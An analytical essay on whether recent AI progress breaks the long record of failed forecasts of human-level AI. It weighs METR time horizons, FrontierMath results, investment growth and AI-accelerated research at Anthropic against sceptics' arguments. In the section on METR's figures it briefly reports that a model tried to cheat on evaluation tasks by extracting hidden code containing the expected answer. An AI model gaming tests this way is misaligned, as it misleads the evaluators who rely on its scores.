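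Forecasts of the year a milestone will arrive create another imbalance, because an early arrival shows the error at once, while a late one cannot be counted as late until the predicted year has passed. Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted when AI would win Olympiad gold, and their forecasts can already be judged because AI reached that standard early. If it had failed in 2025, nobody would have recorded an error in the other direction, since most of the forecast years still lay ahead. The scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are therefore better evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, even though the misses were smaller.

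To find out whose long-range forecasts to trust, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100, including the risk from AI. The more accurate short-range forecasters did not consistently hold any particular view. The tournament's next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

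## Is there good reason to think that recent progress breaks the pattern?

A forecaster may give AGI a 1% chance by 2030 after studying current AI systems closely, or just because earlier forecasts were so often wrong. The joke that AI is always ten years away relies on the second kind of reasoning, that present forecasts of human-level AI will fail because past ones did. Gary Marcus came close to this argument in a keynote at the Royal Society in October 2025. According to R&D World, he said that for a quarter of a century people had been telling him they would solve the problem next year with a little more data.

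The more the new forecasts resemble the old ones, the more the old ones' record tells us about the new. People who think the new forecasts differ point to measured trends, systems that can do many kinds of work, how quickly AI masters new benchmarks, the money being spent, and AI's growing part in building its successors. The evidence for this last point became much stronger in November 2026.

### Measuring the trend

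In 1957 Simon could mention a program that told O from A and another that proved theorems, but he had no scale for comparing them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has since proposed one. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled human needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

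METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security to do self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, and times them. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the model should succeed at 33% of four-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is half an hour. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works, which is usually several times less than a person would need.

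| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures are from the table that METR (2026) published with its current set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years, doubling every four and a half months or faster.

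The last figure is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. The other figures are less exact than they look. GPT-5's horizon, for example, was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's result also depended heavily on how METR (2026) treated its attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

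A doubled time horizon also doesn't mean doubled ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which every degree is the same increase in temperature. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may take a larger or smaller improvement than going from eight hours to sixteen. Exponential growth in task length therefore doesn't show that AI's underlying ability is growing exponentially.

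Even so, this is better evidence than most early forecasters had. Moravec and Kurzweil also extrapolated a measured trend, but theirs was in computer power, an input to AI, while METR measures what AI systems can do. Its trend would need seven more doublings to get from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours. It would reach that length in late 2028 at the recent pace, or in spring 2030 at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. The trend doesn't show whether a machine that can do a year's worth of self-contained programming has human-level intelligence.

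### From tests to jobs

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR does not claim this, and explains on its page that even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. The people it times are new to each project, like a freelancer on the first day, so a task that takes them eight hours might take an experienced employee much less time. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score.

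The horizon also differs between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends in these areas, but with horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all paid work to span several orders of magnitude.

Horizons also look much shorter at a higher success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes, at most a fifth of its 50% horizon. Progress at the 80% level was still fast. In April 2026, when the record 80% horizon was an hour and a half, the institute asked its panel how high it would be by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and Mythos Preview nearly reached that before the survey closed in May.

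The best case against reading too much into these numbers comes from the AI companies' own data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures OpenAI and Google published on how often their agents complete real research tasks. He estimates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 to 41 times longer.

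OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check because it estimates success rates for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and for tasks that would take four to eight. The last two rows of the table come from drawing METR's curve through those two points, placed at the geometric midpoints of the ranges (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
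| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon at OpenAI doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, but the 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. Agents could sometimes do much longer tasks than before, but they had not become much more dependable on short ones. The agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since the curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% figures extend it to much shorter tasks than those measured. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would have held the success rate down.

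If the estimate is roughly right, the size of the gap matters less than how fast the real-world horizon is growing. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the real-world horizon doubles every five months, it will reach today's benchmark figures in about two years. At the slower pace of the 80% horizon, that would take about eight years. Naam and the people he criticises could agree on every number for October 2026 and still disagree about the rate of growth.

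### One system, many kinds of work

Most early successes came from programs that did one thing, such as proving theorems or playing chess. Anyone who expected this work to lead to human-level AI had to assume that someone would find a way to combine such skills, or a general method behind them all. A single language model can now write code, translate, discuss a contract and explain a proof, so forecasters no longer have to assume that one program can have many skills.

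But a model that can do many things may not do them well enough to work unsupervised. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the study. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that led its index of AI capabilities.

A test called GDPx gave a similar result. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis set AI agents long, realistic tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. The best agent completed 12% of them, and every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some of the scores in other fields. Also, start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks, so they had a commercial interest in finding things that models can't yet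 do.

Part of the problem is that AI models are unreliable. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its new model answered 62.5% of a set of data-analysis questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model would be about 91% accurate on each attempt (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625). At that rate, an employer would probably still want somebody to check the answers.

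AI lags further behind in physical work, though its use there is no longer confined to demonstrations. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind's robotics model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive for a robot, but a person who made the same number of errors, one in every 25 parts, might not keep the job. GPT-5, despite its breadth, also scored zero on learning on the job under the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, and nearly every occupation needs that ability.

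### Fourteen months on FrontierMath

Computers took about four decades to go from playing poor chess to beating the world champion. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, fourteen months later. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch had found many errors in FrontierMath and replaced Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43 problems.

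The correction explains very little of the rise. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if the same share of the original Tier 4 had been impossible to get right, a model that solved 5% of the whole set would have solved less than 9% of the sound problems.

A more serious worry is contamination, in which a model has already seen the test problems, or close copies of them, during training. This does happen. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used ARC-AGI's colour code without being given it. But contamination is unlikely to be the main reason that models have become good at mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model had also helped to solve long-standing open problems, and the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. If these claims hold up, contamination can't explain the results, because there were no known solutions to include in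 the training data.

It is less clear what success in mathematics implies about other work. Companies improve their models partly through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. This works best when a computer can check the result, as it can in much of mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

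METR examined this difference in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), whose results are relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks. But when METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

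Dreyfus would have recognised this very fast progress on the problems that suit the field's best method. Assuming that the remaining problems are of the same kind would be the first-step fallacy. Researchers in the 1960s were slow to report the difficulties, however, whereas METR published them alongside the successes.

### How long can the money keep growing?

The expert-systems boom of the 1980s was worth billions of dollars a year. Companies will probably spend $650–700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone, by the estimate Matthews gives. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) also grew, by 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026.

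Some of that acceleration comes from adding the companies' revenues together. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster even if neither company does. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it makes up most of the total.

More money should raise the chance of success in any year, because it buys more experiments and larger models. Davidson's estimate rose accordingly when he counted computing power instead of years. But spending cannot keep growing this fast for long. Spending of $700 billion that doubled every year would exceed the output of the world economy in about eight years. Shortages of chips, electricity or willing investors would presumably stop the growth well before then. In 2025 METR called the pace of investment "potentially unsustainable".

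This argument should make people expect human-level AI sooner while spending on AI is growing, and later if that growth ends before human-level AI arrives. Someone who relies on the argument in 2026 should be ready to lengthen their forecast in the early 2030s if human-level AI still hasn't arrived.

### AI that helps to build AI

People have hoped since the Dartmouth proposal that machines would improve themselves. If AI speeds up AI research, past progress is a poor guide to future progress, because the researchers of the 1970s and 1980s had no such help. Until the autumn of 2026, a sceptic could reply that nobody had found a sustained doubling of the pace, but that is no longer true of Anthropic.

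Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the speed-up was probably due to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives METR's estimate of AI's share as about 80%.

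The doubling comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much harder to see without Anthropic's unreleased models, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result also surprised METR's own team.

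There are good reasons for caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Outsiders can't check much of the rest, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

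Analysts also disagree about the cause. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. These findings may be compatible, since money also buys staff, data and experiments, but AI can't account for 80% of the speed-up if spending accounts for most of it.

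People still seem central to the work, judging by OpenAI's figures. In October its agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. Still, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. Zvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" in capability for AI self-improvement.

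A doubling at one company over one year is less than many forecasts of explosive progress require. In a small 2025 survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts gave a median chance of 20% that AI progress would triple in speed for two years before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. This tripling has not happened, but Anthropic's doubling came more than two years before the 2029 deadline. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this.

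### The slower forecasts

The best-known forecast of slow progress comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. He said that AI agents could not yet use computers well or remember what people taught them, and he expected these and other faults to take about ten years to fix. Agents have become a good deal better at using computers since then, but learning on the job still seems to be a serious weakness.

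Karpathy's decade ends in 2035, seven years before the date in the latest AI Impacts survey and 15 years before the Forecasting Research Institute's expert median, although all three use different definitions. His forecast sounds sceptical to people who work on AI in San Francisco, but it would have been among the more optimistic ones in either survey.

Yann LeCun objects to the method. In September 2026 the French publication Alliancy quoted him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, their performance may keep improving for years without reaching that level, because a new idea is needed, and the field would again be waiting for one. Human-level AI might still be close, since somebody could have the idea next year, perhaps with the help of a language model.

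Marcus also thinks the method is wrong. In his 2025 keynote he compared the *scaling laws*, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably with more data and computing power, to Moore's law, which described the growth of computer chips for decades and then stopped holding. He cited Meta's Llama 4, which disappointed people, and GPT-5, which he called "just okay", as signs that the gains from scaling were fading. Progress in the year since then has weakened this argument. Models beat FrontierMath's hardest tier, and the time horizon of the best models grew several times longer.

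Marcus could reply that companies got these results by adding reinforcement learning and other techniques, and not just by making models larger. That would be fair, but it weakens the link with the quarter-century of broken promises he cites. If researchers respond to the limits of one technique by adding another that works, the limits of the first are a poor guide to when they will succeed. His other complaint, that models fail outside what they were trained on, has held up better, as METR's results on judgement suggest. In September 2026 he was still disputing that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

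Toby Ord gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown, which concerns computing power. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post, shows how this could happen. It estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing power. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without adding more computing power overall, but one that already uses 50% can only double it.

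This is a good argument because it explains both why recent progress has been fast and why it might not stay fast. But a slowdown would not necessarily mean a long wait. The forum post predicted a slowdown and still gave a median of three years to AGI. Ord doubts that anyone can pin the date down, so he is better described as uncertain than as expecting a long wait.

### What the old failures can show

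Even a long list of failed forecasts may contain few independent failures. Laplace's rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures. If each of the 15 failed forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala counted is a separate try, the next forecast has a 1 in 17 chance of being right. But most of the 15 dated from before the AI winter, and the forecasters read one another's work and shared many assumptions. If the 15 amount to two bursts of shared optimism, and so to two tries, the chance is 1 in 4. Neither figure is a serious estimate, but the difference illustrates why failures that share a cause are weaker evidence against the next forecast than the same number of independent failures.

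Some of the reasons the old forecasts failed also apply less today. Researchers in the 1960s wrote rules by hand and found that they could not write down enough of what people know. Language models get much of that knowledge from text, so this obstacle is a poor reason to doubt a forecast made in 2026. Forecasters can also get feedback sooner. Simon had to wait ten years to find out whether he was wrong about chess, but people who forecast benchmark scores find out within a year or so, and some have been too pessimistic.

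Other causes of failed forecasts remain. Forecasters can still mistake the tasks they can measure for the whole job, then discover requirements nobody had listed. They can still become most confident just after a new method's first successes. Within days of METR's report on Anthropic, several well-known forecasters shortened their timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some were overreacting. He put the chance of an AI that could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slowed the work down.

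That forecast is for about two years ahead, so people can check it soon. Until then, agents' success rates on real research at OpenAI and Google are probably a better guide than another benchmark record. If their 80% horizon on that research starts doubling every few months, the old failures will be weak evidence against the new forecasts. If it is still around a quarter of an hour in 2028, Bar-Hillel's explanation of why machine translation once seemed "just around the corner" will fit this period too.
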